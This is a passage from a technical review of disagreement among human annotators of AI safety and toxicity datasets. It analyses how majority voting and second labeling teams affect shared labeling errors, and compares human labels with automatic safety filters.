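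To estimate how such differences affect safety labels, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaged each set to reach a verdict. Of the 450 pairs concerning bias, South Asian, Latine and Black annotators each tended to flag 24 to 28 that everyone else passed, or about 6%. That share is modest, but if one team missed these pairs, a similar team would probably miss them too.

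The pairs in DIVE come from a public contest to find unsafe images, so the person who submitted each pair had already judged it. Five annotators trained in safety policy had also rated each pair. By majority vote, they flagged only 24% of the pairs, and they often didn't flag bias that the diverse annotators considered harmful. In DICES, the policy expert was stricter than the other raters, so policy training evidently doesn't consistently make annotators stricter or more lenient.

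The way Rastogi and colleagues selected the pairs probably exaggerates this reversal. They preferred pairs that three of six people had called unsafe, but one of the three was always the person who submitted the image. Only two of the five policy annotators had therefore called these pairs unsafe, and the majority had said "safe". Their next choice was pairs that only one policy annotator had flagged. They also scored the diverse annotators using the higher of each person's two ratings. The policy annotators' high rate of apparent misses therefore came partly from how the comparison was set up.

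Selection explains less of the difference between kinds of harm. The policy annotators missed bias more often than they missed sexual or violent images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that experts and diverse annotators often disagreed about bias. The two groups disagreed less about sexual and violent content, but experts considered some violent images unsafe that the diverse annotators considered safe. The same happened with many DICES conversations.

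Rastogi and colleagues also ran two automatic image filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, on the same pairs. Both filters and the majority of policy annotators passed the same 307 of the 450 bias pairs (68%). All three passed 38% of the sexually explicit pairs and 35% of the violent ones. Some of these images may be harmless, but where the diverse annotators are right to object, all three made the same mistake.

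### Prompts on a scale from 0 to 100

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of requests to an AI system rather than its replies. One hundred Americans each rated all 150 requests from 0 to 100, assuming the system would give a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top.

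Li and colleagues wanted borderline cases, so they had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm chose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, with a target of 64% from the three middle levels and 2% from the two extremes. People's average ratings broadly followed the intended levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

Disagreement was greatest from the middle of the scale to fairly high levels of harm, and lower at both ends. Kennedy and colleagues' model of hate speech predicts the same pattern. One prompt that divided annotators was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. It sounds scholarly, but someone at risk could misuse an accurate answer.

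PluriHarms has no expert verdict, so it shows how people's opinions vary but not how often they are wrong. Converting its ratings into harm shares also requires a cutoff, as with Kumar and colleagues' toxicity scale. With a cutoff of 50, a prompt that half the annotators rate 45 and half rate 55 gets the same harm share as one that half rate 10 and half rate 90, even though the annotators nearly agree about the first prompt and strongly disagree about the second.

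Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in ratings, with child harm, self-harm and crime among those that raised ratings most. The annotators' backgrounds, values and other measured traits explained 2% on their own and 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. Traits that a recruitment form could record therefore leave much of the difference in strictness between annotators unexplained. But a person's strictness is partly consistent from prompt to prompt. The language model GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings were off by an average of 20 points after it saw 100 of that person's other ratings, and by 25 points after it saw only the pool's averages.

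None of these datasets is a random sample of what people say to AI systems, so none measures how often annotators would disagree about ordinary conversations.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators per item | Answers | How researchers chose the items | Outside verdict | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, 2023 | 350 conversations | 104 | safe, unsafe, unsure | Attempts to provoke a chatbot, balanced between safe and unsafe | Safety expert | Public |
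| DICES-990, 2023 | 990 conversations | 60–70 | safe, unsafe, unsure | Attempts to provoke a chatbot | None for safety | Public |
| DIVE, 2025 | 1,000 prompts with images | 20–30 | Five-point scale | Contest entries that divided earlier annotators | Five policy annotators | Public |
| PluriHarms, 2026 | 150 prompts | 100 | 0 to 100 | Synthetic prompts, mostly borderline | None | Promised on publication |

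### What a yes-or-no safety label leaves out

Safety filters commonly learn from labels that divide items into harmful and harmless. Li and colleagues tested one such filter, WildGuard, on the PluriHarms prompts. Its yes-or-no answers, treated as ratings of 0 or 100, differed from people's ratings by 40 points on average, slightly more than random numbers did, at 39. Its probabilities were a little closer, at 36.

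This is a harsh test, because a filter that can output only 0 or 100 will be far from a typical rating of a borderline prompt even when it outputs the closer of the two. PluriHarms mostly excludes clear cases, so the result does not show that WildGuard fails on them. But a developer who sees only the yes-or-no output cannot tell which prompts people would disagree about, or which ones two labeling teams might both misjudge.

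The same caution applies to the labels in BeaverTails. Pairs of language models give conflicting labels less often on its samples than people do in DICES-350, but the items differ. Repeated human labels of the same answers would allow a fairer comparison.

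## Is the disagreement error, ambiguity or a difference of values?

When five annotators split three to two on a comment, the vote does not show why. Someone may have clicked the wrong button. The comment may have two plausible readings, or the annotators may read it the same way but disagree about what counts as harmful. The instructions may also not settle the case. The cause matters to a developer because majority voting removes some of the resulting mistakes, but a new team of annotators will repeat others.

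### Four causes of a split vote

An annotator labeled the tweet "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) give this as an example of carelessness. Suppose annotators slip like this on a random 5% of items, giving the opposite of the answer they meant. On items that everyone would otherwise label correctly, the majority of a team of five is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, and the majorities of two such teams are both wrong on about one item in 750,000. Slips usually raise the error rate, but they also make items more similar in difficulty. An item whose difficulty is θ when everyone pays attention has difficulty 0.05 + 0.9θ with slips, so the variance in difficulty falls by 19%.

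Another tweet in the same paper reports that white bystanders with rifles taunted George Floyd protesters for having no guns. Some readers will recognize the taunt as a quotation, and others may take it for the author's own words. If 70% of the pool adopts the reading that the reference label rejects, a majority vote of five annotators is wrong 84% of the time, so voting makes the mistake more frequent. A second team of five from the same pool usually repeats the mistake, and both teams are wrong 70% of the time.

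The meaning of "2nd wave about to be a bitch" is clear, but some annotators find the word "bitch" offensive and others don't. If a policy allows swearing that isn't aimed at anyone, the annotators who object are wrong, and θ is the share of the pool that is stricter than the policy. A second team from the same pool will probably contain a similar share of strict people, but a team from a more relaxed population might label the tweet correctly.

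Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. Suppose the guidelines forbid attacks on "groups" but don't specify whether a political movement counts as one. Annotators would disagree about every tweet that attacks a movement, such as one that calls Black Lives Matter a terrorist organization. If most of them guess the developer's intention wrongly, so will most of a second team with the same guidelines. Adding one sentence to the guidelines could prevent the disagreement.

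### A linguist's classification of offensive tweets

Sandri and colleagues tried to find out how common each cause is. A trained linguist assigned one or more causes of disagreement to each of 2,574 political tweets from 2020 on which five annotators had not all agreed. "Missing information" covers tweets that depend on absent context, such as a pronoun that refers to an earlier message. "Subjectivity" covers swearing, threats and topics on which annotators' politics may affect their judgment.

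| Main cause | Three-to-two splits | Four-to-one splits |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 (66%) | 703 (67%) |
| Ambiguity | 302 (20%) | 201 (19%) |
| Missing information | 218 (14%) | 142 (13%) |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 (0.1%) | 10 (0.9%) |

On these figures, annotators' values and sensitivities cause two-thirds of the disagreement, and carelessness causes almost none. The figure for carelessness is low partly because the dataset's strict quality control had already excluded careless annotators. The method would also miss most slips, because the linguist had no explanations from the annotators and could recognize a slip only if the tweet was too plain for any other cause to fit. If someone clicked the wrong button on a tweet containing a swear word, for example, the disagreement would look subjective.

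The count for subjectivity has a similar weakness. Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias mainly from a tweet's topic, since bias is likely when the subject is divisive, and nearly all these tweets concern divisive subjects. Their taxonomy has no category for unclear instructions, so any disagreements caused by them must have been counted under other categories. They place a tweet calling Black Lives Matter a terrorist organization under personal bias, though a vague definition of "offensive" could just as easily have caused the disagreement.

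The linguist assigned more than one cause to about 40% of the tweets, and the table counts only the one she or he considered most probable. A second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists' agreement had a kappa of 0.591. If that sample had the same mix of causes as the table, the linguists chose the same main cause for about four in five tweets.

### Annotators who sorted their own disagreements

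Schouten and colleagues had the annotators of ToxiREX explain their disagreements themselves. Three experts had labeled the English comments by identifying what each comment implied and then answering questions about the implication, such as whether it was negative and whether it concerned the past, present or future. They later reviewed their differing answers and put each disagreement into one of five classes:

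- **error**: at least one annotator had made a mistake
- **orthogonal**: the answers differed but were all correct
- **conditional**: the difference followed from an earlier disagreement
- **subjective**: the annotators had interpreted the comment differently, but accepted each other's readings as valid
- **disjunct**: none of the above, usually because an annotator rejected someone else's reading

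The share of errors varied greatly between questions. On whether the implication concerned the past, present or future, the three annotators gave identical answers for 34% of comments. Another 34% were orthogonal disagreements, 19% were subjective and only 4% were pure errors. On whether the implication was positive, neutral or negative, they gave identical answers for 55% of comments, and 21% were errors. Mistakes therefore account for about 6% of the disagreements about time but nearly half of those about tone, even though the same people labeled the same comments.

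The analysis covers only 47 of the 499 English comments, and the annotators had already agreed that all 47 had a toxic implication. A filter that only separates harmful from safe comments would treat them all alike. The results therefore concern why people consider a comment toxic, and are of little use for estimating how often they wrongly call one toxic. The annotators also settled the classes partly by discussion, and colleagues may be lenient in judging whether a reading is defensible.

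### Checking labels against the annotators' own reasons

For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected annotators' reasons along with their labels. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

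The items had an average of 1.76 different labels each at first, or 878 in total, and 749 remained after the researchers removed these errors. If every item has at least one right label, the annotators withdrew about a third of the extra labels. Only 642 labels remained when the researchers kept those with an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, which removed more than 60% of the extra labels. The estimated share of error therefore nearly doubles when colleagues decide what was a mistake instead of the original annotator.

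One item shows how the two standards can conflict. The text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the question is whether they can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected that answer, but two colleagues accepted it.

The study also shows that unusual labels are often valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them in an earlier project. The annotators who gave the 100 least popular labels later judged 35 of them to be errors, more than the roughly 15 expected by chance, but stood by the other 65. Treating the majority label as correct would count nearly all of these labels as errors. However, the items came from a collection selected for disagreement, so valid minority labels are probably rarer in ordinary data.

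Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed these data with a model that separates the effects of the item, the annotator and the occasion. When the consensus label was treated as correct, annotators mislabeled a typical item about 18% of the time, compared with 32% for an item one standard deviation harder and 10% for an item one standard deviation easier. When Chew and colleagues counted as errors only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected, the differences between items almost vanished and the differences between annotators became large.

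If this second result is right, Var(θ) comes almost entirely from disagreements in which annotators stand by their answers. Labels that annotators themselves reject would then fall on the same items about as often as chance predicts. But the estimate is fragile because there are only four annotators and few such labels. Chew and colleagues warn that sparse data can make it hard to separate item effects from annotator effects.

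### The case for thresholds in HateXplain

HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues use these highlights to argue that many disagreements come from different thresholds for hate. They took the 405 test posts that all three annotators considered harmful but disagreed about whether to label hate speech or merely offensive. They measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical highlights).

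In 58% of the pairs that chose different labels, the overlap in highlighted words was above 0.5, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators considered the same evidence but judged it differently, which is hard to explain by careless reading.

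This is evidence against the idea that most of these annotators had overlooked part of the post, but it does not show that they understood the words in the same way. Two people may both highlight a slur that one reads as an attack and the other as a joke between friends. The highlights would also match if someone understood the post and then picked the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to separate thresholds from noise.

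Annotators' explanations reveal more than highlights, and in natural language inference they suggest that disagreement comes more from different readings than from different thresholds. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label. If thresholds were the main cause, people who gave the same reason would often choose different labels. No comparable test exists for the HateXplain posts, and people's thresholds for hate may well differ more than their thresholds for logical inference.

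Even if the threshold explanation is correct, these disputes disappear once a developer merges the two classes into "harmful". They would matter for a platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts.

### When annotators contradict themselves

Disagreements due to stable values or thresholds should persist when the same people label the same items again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) tested this in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They had 22 people who spoke both German and English label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. Annotators gave the same answer both times in only 74.5% of cases. Two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time.

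These two figures make it possible to split the disagreement rate, D, into two parts. Let W be the probability that one person gives different answers on two occasions, and let q be the probability that a particular person calls a particular item harmful on any one occasion. If the two answers are independent given q, then

D = W + 2 × E[Var(q)]

where Var(q) is the variance of q across people for a given item. Only the last term depends on differences between people. W would remain even if the whole pool consisted of copies of one typical annotator.

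Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, ran a similar experiment on other tasks, with 16 annotators and a gap of two weeks. They chose 50 items per task on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and took the offensive language items from the same political tweets Sandri and colleagues used.

| Task | Two people disagree (D) | One person contradicts themselves (W) | W as a share of D |
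|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35.8% | 25.5% | 71% |
| Offensive tweets | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Natural language inference | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |

Stable differences between people therefore account for at most about 30% of the disagreement on hate speech and 20% on offensive tweets. These differences include how people read a text or understood the instructions, so values alone must account for less.

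These shares are approximate. Annotators who remember their earlier answers will seem more consistent than they are, and those who have changed their minds will seem less consistent. One hate speech annotator repeated their earlier answer only 20% of the time, far below chance, and may have confused the answer buttons, whose order the researchers shuffled. Without that person, the average self-contradiction rate would still be about 23%. Half the texts appeared in a different language the second time, but this did not make annotators less consistent.

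Training may make annotators considerably more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues mention an earlier project in which closely supervised experts labeled abusive language twice and agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for the hate speech annotators. Few other datasets allow the comparison, because researchers seldom measure self-agreement. *Consistency is Key* searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported it.

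Many of the hate speech annotators were probably torn over the same texts, and a second team probably would be too. Random slips, which a majority vote would remove, would produce about as many self-contradictions if otherwise consistent annotators made them on 15% of answers. But random slips would be spread evenly over the texts, while the actual contradictions were more common on texts that divided different people. The correlation between annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other was 0.62. The majority verdict of the 22 annotators also changed on 11.6% of texts, and random slips would hardly ever overturn a clear majority in a group that size.

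### How much of the disagreement is difficulty?

If someone has a settled, unchanged view of a text but calls it hateful in March and harmless in April, at least one of the two labels is wrong by their own standard. With a self-contradiction rate of 25.5%, at least half that share, or about 13% of all labels, must be wrong in this sense. Plank's objection to calling disagreement error therefore doesn't apply to all of the disagreement, because these errors would remain even if each annotator were judged only against their own view. Some annotators may have no settled view of an ambiguous text, but then their label is close to arbitrary, and a developer has good reason to call the text difficult.

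This conflicts with the linguist's judgment that two-thirds of the disputed tweets were subjective cases. Both findings can be true if people's sensitivity to a swear word changes from day to day. An annotator's reaction to a tweet may then be personal without reflecting a lasting difference in values.

Attempts to sort individual items by the cause of disagreement have not been reliable enough to answer this question. Abercrombie and colleagues suggested that an item is subjective if annotators disagree with each other but give the same answers when they label it again, and ambiguous if their own answers change too. To test this, two researchers read the items and labeled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.26 for offensive tweets and 0.47 for natural language inference, and their labels did not predict how often annotators agreed with each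 other or with themselves. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that the reasons annotators gave for their answers differed from those that linguists had proposed, so an outsider's plausible explanation of a disagreement may be wrong.

If a written policy settles an item, a wrong label counts toward θ(x) whatever its cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, and a developer can test for it by clarifying the guidelines or asking the same people again. Without a policy, only the disagreement that comes from annotators contradicting themselves can fairly be called difficulty. Such contradictions still accounted for most of the measured disagreement in both experiments, although the annotators were online workers with little training.

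## What does the spread of difficulty imply for two labeling teams?

Majority voting removes many mistakes, but mainly on items that most annotators label correctly. The mistakes that remain are mostly on the hardest items, where a second team is likely to make them too. In the example below, five-person teams make far fewer errors than single annotators, but two teams make the same error about as often as two single annotators do.

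### From one annotator to a majority

A team of five gives the wrong label if three, four or all five of its members are wrong. For any odd number of annotators n, the team difficulty is the total probability of all such outcomes:

h(θ;n) = Σ C(n,k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of annotators who are wrong. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that an even-sized team that settles ties by coin toss is exactly as accurate as a team with one member fewer, so we need to analyze only odd-sized teams.

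For two teams from the same pool, team difficulty takes the place of θ in Eckhardt and Lee's formula:

P(both teams wrong) = E[h(θ;n)²] = (E[h(θ;n)])² + Var(h(θ;n))

The formula treats both teams as random draws, which real teams may not be.

The table gives the probability that a team is wrong on items of four difficulties.

| Difficulty, θ | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 21 annotators |
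|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.12% | 0.008% | below 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 17.4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 82.6% |

In a large team, the share of members who are wrong is close to θ. The team's vote is therefore nearly always right if θ is below one half, so h approaches 0, and nearly always wrong if θ is above one half, so h approaches 1. Voting thus widens the spread of team difficulty, which makes the two teams' errors coincide more often than chance would predict.

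### An example with three kinds of items

Suppose 80% of items have a difficulty of 0.02 and another 15% have a difficulty of 0.2. The last 5% have a difficulty of 0.6, so most annotators get them wrong. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles a stream of comments in which a few contain insults that most annotators don't recognize.

A single annotator errs on 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 7.6% of items. Two annotators are both wrong on 2.4% of items, found by squaring the three difficulties before averaging. This is about four times the 0.58% expected if their errors were independent. For teams of five, the difficulties become 0.00008, 0.058 and 0.683. Each team then errs on 4.3% of items, and both err on 2.4%, about 13 times the 0.18% expected under independence.

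| Annotators per team | One team wrong | Both teams wrong | Multiple of the independent figure | Second wrong, given that the first is | Teams give different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 2.4% | 4 | 32% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 9 | 46% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 13 | 56% | 3.8% |
| 11 | 3.9% | 2.8% | 18 | 72% | 2.2% |
| 21 | 4.1% | 3.4% | 20 | 82% | 1.5% |
| Very many | 5% | 5% | 20 | 100% | 0% |

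The hardest 5% of items account for 39% of a single annotator's errors and 80% of a five-person team's. So when one team of five is wrong, the item is probably one of the hardest, and the chance that the second team is also wrong rises from 32% to 56%. These items account for 98% of the errors that two such teams share.

Suppose again that the developer sends items with conflicting labels to an expert, and that the expert always gives the reference label. With two single annotators, the expert sees 10.3% of items, and 2.4% of all items keep a wrong label. With two teams of five, the expert sees 3.8% of items, and 2.4% of all items still keep a wrong label. The eight extra labels per item reduce the expert's work by nearly two-thirds but leave the number of undetected errors almost unchanged. With two teams of 21, undetected errors become more common.

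Separate teams are still a better use of ten labels than one large vote. If the developer pooled all ten and tossed a coin for ties, 4.0% of items would get the wrong label, and the developer could not use disagreement between teams to find any of those items.

The developer can catch more errors by looking at the vote counts as well as the two verdicts. When both teams vote three to two for the same label, their verdicts agree even though four of the ten annotators chose the other label. This happens on 1.5% of items in the example, and the shared verdict is wrong on about two-fifths of them. Sending all of these items to the expert would remove about 27% of the undetected errors.

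### Which side of one half?

If the difficulty of the hardest items falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and everything else stays the same, two annotators disagree about these items just as often as before, because 2θ(1 − θ) is 0.48 in both cases. The error rate of single annotators falls only slightly, from 7.6% to 6.6%.

The effect on teams is much larger. A team of five is now wrong on 32% of the hardest items instead of 68%, and its overall error rate falls from 4.3% to 2.5%. Two teams are both wrong on 0.55% of items instead of 2.4%. As the teams grow, this figure tends to zero instead of 5%.

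The two cases can come from the same labels, because a 60–40 split gives a θ of 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the reference label. Someone with unlimited labels but no reference label would know that 5% of items divide the pool, but not whether two teams of five share errors on one item in 42 or one in 180.

Knowing the error rate as well narrows the range less than one might expect. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) asks what two answers per item, checked against the truth, imply about larger votes. The paper is about repeated calls to a language model, but the same mathematics applies to annotators drawn from a pool. Two answers per item determine only the error rate and the coincident error rate of single annotators.

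The original example has an error rate of 7.6% and a coincident error rate of 2.4%. From these rates, Liu's formulas give a range of 3.0% to 5.7% for the error rate of a three-person team, and 0 to 9.4% for that of a very large team. Two very large teams give the same answer to nearly every item, so their coincident error rate has the same range of 0 to 9.4%.

Liu also gives a simple test for teams of three. Such a team is sure to make fewer errors than one person if two annotators disagree more than twice as often as they are both wrong. The example passes easily, since two annotators disagree on 10.3% of items and are both wrong on 2.4%. The test does not apply to larger teams. At the upper end of Liu's range, a very large team would make more errors than a single annotator.

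A developer who wants fewer shared errors may therefore gain more from changing what annotators believe about the hardest items than from hiring more annotators. In the example, a clearer guideline that changed the minds of one in five annotators about those items would cut the shared errors of five-person teams by three-quarters. Enlarging the teams to 21 people without changing the guideline would increase shared errors by more than two-fifths.

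### When does a larger team help?

Eckhardt and Lee prove a condition under which a majority vote is, on average, at least as accurate as a single version. For labels, the condition is that every range of difficulty above one half contains no more items than the range equally far below one half. For example, there must be no more items with difficulty between 0.6 and 0.7 than between 0.3 and 0.4. The condition always holds if no item has a difficulty above one half.

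The proof relies on a symmetry in h. A vote of five lowers the chance of error by 8.3 percentage points on an item of difficulty 0.4 and raises it by the same amount on an item of difficulty 0.6. The proof can therefore pair each item above one half with an item below one half whose drop in error makes up for the increase.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for voting to help. The original example violates it, with 5% of items at 0.6 and none at 0.4, but voting still helps because it removes so many errors on the easier items. A low average error rate does not guarantee that voting helps. Eckhardt and Lee describe a case in which 60% of programs fail on a small set of inputs and none fail on any others. Enlarging the voting system then always makes it less reliable, even though single programs rarely fail. They consider such a case perhaps highly unlikely. A similar case seems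 more plausible in labeling, since a coded insult that most annotators miss would have this effect if the other comments were plain.

Their condition also concerns the accuracy of one team, not the errors that two teams share. Suppose a single annotator mislabels half the items with probability 0.4 and the other half with probability 0.6. Voting leaves the overall error rate at 50%, because the gains and losses cancel. But the chance that both labels are wrong rises from 26% for two single annotators to 28% for two teams of five, because it depends on the square of each item's error rate, which gives more weight to the items that got worse.

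Adding annotators can lower a team's error rate up to some size and then raise it. Eckhardt and Lee construct a distribution of difficulty for which the failure rate is lowest with seven versions and then rises, though it stays below that of a single version. In the three-group example, the error rate is lowest, at 3.9%, with 11 annotators. Errors shared by both teams are least common with three annotators per team, so two teams check each other best at a smaller size than the one that makes each team most accurate.

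Liu explains such turning points with an exact expression for the effect of two more votes. When a team grows from n to n + 2 members, its chance of error on an item changes by

C(n, (n + 1)/2) × [θ(1 − θ)]^((n + 1)/2) × (2θ − 1)

The two new annotators can change the result only if the original team was split by a single vote. The last factor is negative for difficulties below one half and positive above it, so as the team grows, an item's error rate either keeps falling or keeps rising. The middle factor shrinks more slowly for difficulties close to one half, so the error rates of those items keep changing after the others have settled. In the example, teams of 11 are wrong on only about 1% of the items at 0.2, so larger teams can barely improve on this, while the error rate on the items at 0.6 is 75% and still rising.

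In one of Liu's examples, adding votes eventually raises the error rate above that of a single answer. If 70% of items have a difficulty of 0.1 and 30% have a difficulty of 0.6, single answers are wrong 25% of the time. The error rate falls to 21% with five votes, then climbs towards 30% as more are added. A developer who tested only teams of one, three and five would see steady improvement and might wrongly conclude that more annotators would help further.

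Researchers have looked for this pattern in practice with language models, because a model can answer the same question many times. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) showed mathematically that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of answers per question grows, if some questions are easy and others hard. According to Liu, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose and then fell in this way on multiple-choice physics questions.

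A mixture of easy and hard questions does not always make accuracy fall, however. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 difficult science questions. For one model, accuracy varied between questions 25 times as much as it would have if all the questions were equally hard. For the other, it varied 17 times as much. Yet in the main test, average accuracy did not fall as the vote combined more answers, and stayed within about half a percentage point.

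Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, asked AI judges whether long reports and coding sessions met specific requirements. Voting among repeated answers from one judge improved accuracy, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. They conclude that further votes cannot correct errors that a judge makes consistently. Repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, so these experiments are better evidence that the gains level off as votes are added than of how many human annotators to hire.

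### The limit for very large teams

As a team grows, its error rate approaches a limit that Eckhardt and Lee give as the share of items with a difficulty above one half, plus half the share at exactly one half. The rate at which two teams are both wrong approaches a similar limit, but with a quarter of the share at exactly one half, since each team independently has a one-in-two chance of error on those items. If no item is at exactly one half, the two limits are equal, so in the limit the two teams make all their errors on the same items.

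DICES-350 allows a rough estimate of this limit. Aroyo and colleagues report that the majority of its 104 annotators contradicted the safety expert on 34% of conversations. If we treat the expert's verdicts as correct, two very large teams from that pool would both be wrong on about 34% of conversations, compared with only 12% if their errors were independent. A developer who compared the labels from these two teams would find almost no conflicts to send to the expert.

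The estimate is least certain for conversations that divided the pool almost evenly, since the majority of a different 104 people might have voted the other way. Smaller teams would also share fewer errors. For example, two teams of five would both be wrong only 47% of the time on a conversation of difficulty 0.6.

A large team from this pool may not even be more accurate than one of its members. The published agreement figures imply that individual annotators have an error rate of 29% or more. If the true rate is between 29% and 34%, very large teams would do worse than individuals, although Liu's test shows that teams of three would do better. If it is well above 34%, very large teams would also do better than individuals.

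The threshold of one half applies only when there are two labels. With three or more, the outcome of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers divide. Suppose 40% of the pool gives the right answer. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, a very large team will almost always be wrong. If they split evenly between two wrong answers, the right answer has the most votes, and the team will almost always be right. Liu proves that the probability of a right answer is not enough to predict how well a vote will do. In a dataset with three classes, such as HateXplain, merging two classes can change a team's error rate.

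### How much does a second team add?

In the example, the ratio of shared errors to the figure expected under independence rises from 4 to 13, but this exaggerates how much worse the five-person teams do relative to independence. Part of the increase comes from their lower error rate, which makes the expected figure very small. An alternative is *redundancy effectiveness*, which Nogueira and colleagues applied to programs written by language models. It is the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieves.

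One can adapt the measure to two labeling teams by counting an error as uncaught only if both make it. Writing E for the error rate of one team,

effectiveness = (E − P(both wrong)) / (E − E²)

For single annotators in the example, the formula gives (7.6 − 2.4)/(7.6 − 0.6), or about 74%. For teams of five, it gives (4.3 − 2.4)/(4.3 − 0.2), or about 46%. The formula also equals 1 minus the correlation between the two teams' errors. That correlation is 0.26 for single annotators and 0.54 for teams of five.

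If the hardest items are at 0.4 instead of 0.6, effectiveness falls much less, from 84% to 79%. For very large teams drawn from the DICES-350 pool, effectiveness would be close to zero because the second team would repeat every error the first team made.

These percentages are not comparable with the 0.44 that Nogueira and colleagues found for majority votes among five programs. They measured what voting adds within one system, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for a problem. Their results do confirm that voting can reduce reliability outside constructed examples. When they combined programs from two of the weaker models, Ministral-3-14b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7b, majority votes among five were less reliable than the average single program.

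Using a second team as a check cannot do this kind of harm, because two teams can never both be wrong more often than one of them is. This holds only for errors that require both teams to be wrong. If either of two safeguards can block a message, a harmful message gets through only when both miss it, but a harmless message is blocked when either one makes a mistake. In the example, at least one of two five-person teams is wrong on 6.2% of items, compared with 4.3% for a single team, so a second safeguard could add false alarms while reducing missed threats.

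Effectiveness can also mislead, because a high percentage may still leave too many joint failures. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) took the missile programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment and paired those from one university with those from the other. The pairs failed together about 11 times per million inputs, while single programs failed 702 times on average. Popov and colleagues point out that this could be described as 30 times worse than independence or as 64 times better than one program. By the formula above, effectiveness is about 98%, but if each joint failure could kill people, the remaining 11 per million might matter more than that percentage.

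They also warn against applying either ratio to another project. If both groups of programs were 100 times more reliable, the first ratio would give one joint failure in a billion inputs and the second would give one in ten million, and there is no theory for choosing between them. The same problem arises with labeling teams. In the three-group example, with the same pool and items throughout, five-person teams have 13 times as many shared errors as independence predicts, while single annotators have only 4 times as many, so a multiple measured on individuals would badly mislead a developer planning for teams.

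## What happens when separate teams label the same items?

A *replication* is a second labeling of the same items, by other annotators or under changed conditions. If both teams come from the same pool and follow the same instructions, disagreement within the first team predicts fairly well how closely the second team's labels will match the first's. Replications support this for word meanings, news videos and textual inference. There is less evidence for toxic comments, and those studies often used deliberately different teams.

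### Averages of many ratings

Wong and Paritosh repeated WordSim-353, a well-known labeling project from 2001 that gave 353 pairs of words similarity scores, each the average of 13 people's ratings. Using the original guidelines, they hired two new groups online and collected 13 ratings per pair from each. They then drew k ratings per pair from each group, averaged them, and measured how well the two sets of averages agreed after correction for chance. This agreement, which they call *k-rater reliability*, was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13.

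The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts such a rise from the reliability of single ratings, r:

reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A share r of the variance in a single rating comes from differences between items, and the remaining 1 − r comes from differences between people rating the same item. Averaging k ratings leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k. With r = 0.574 and k = 13, the formula gives 0.946, close to the observed 0.940. Wong and Paritosh found that two ratings per pair were enough to predict the whole curve up to 13 ratings.

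The formula also works for the share of annotators who label an item harmful, because a share is an average of zeros and ones. The Wikipedia comments from 2016 had an inter-rater reliability of 0.45 and ten labels each, so their harm shares have a reliability of 0.89. In DICES-350, inter-rater reliability was only about 0.17, but the formula gives 0.96 for shares based on all 104 annotators. A second group of 104 people from the same pool would give each conversation nearly the same harm share, and would therefore contradict the safety expert on most of the conversations where the first group did.

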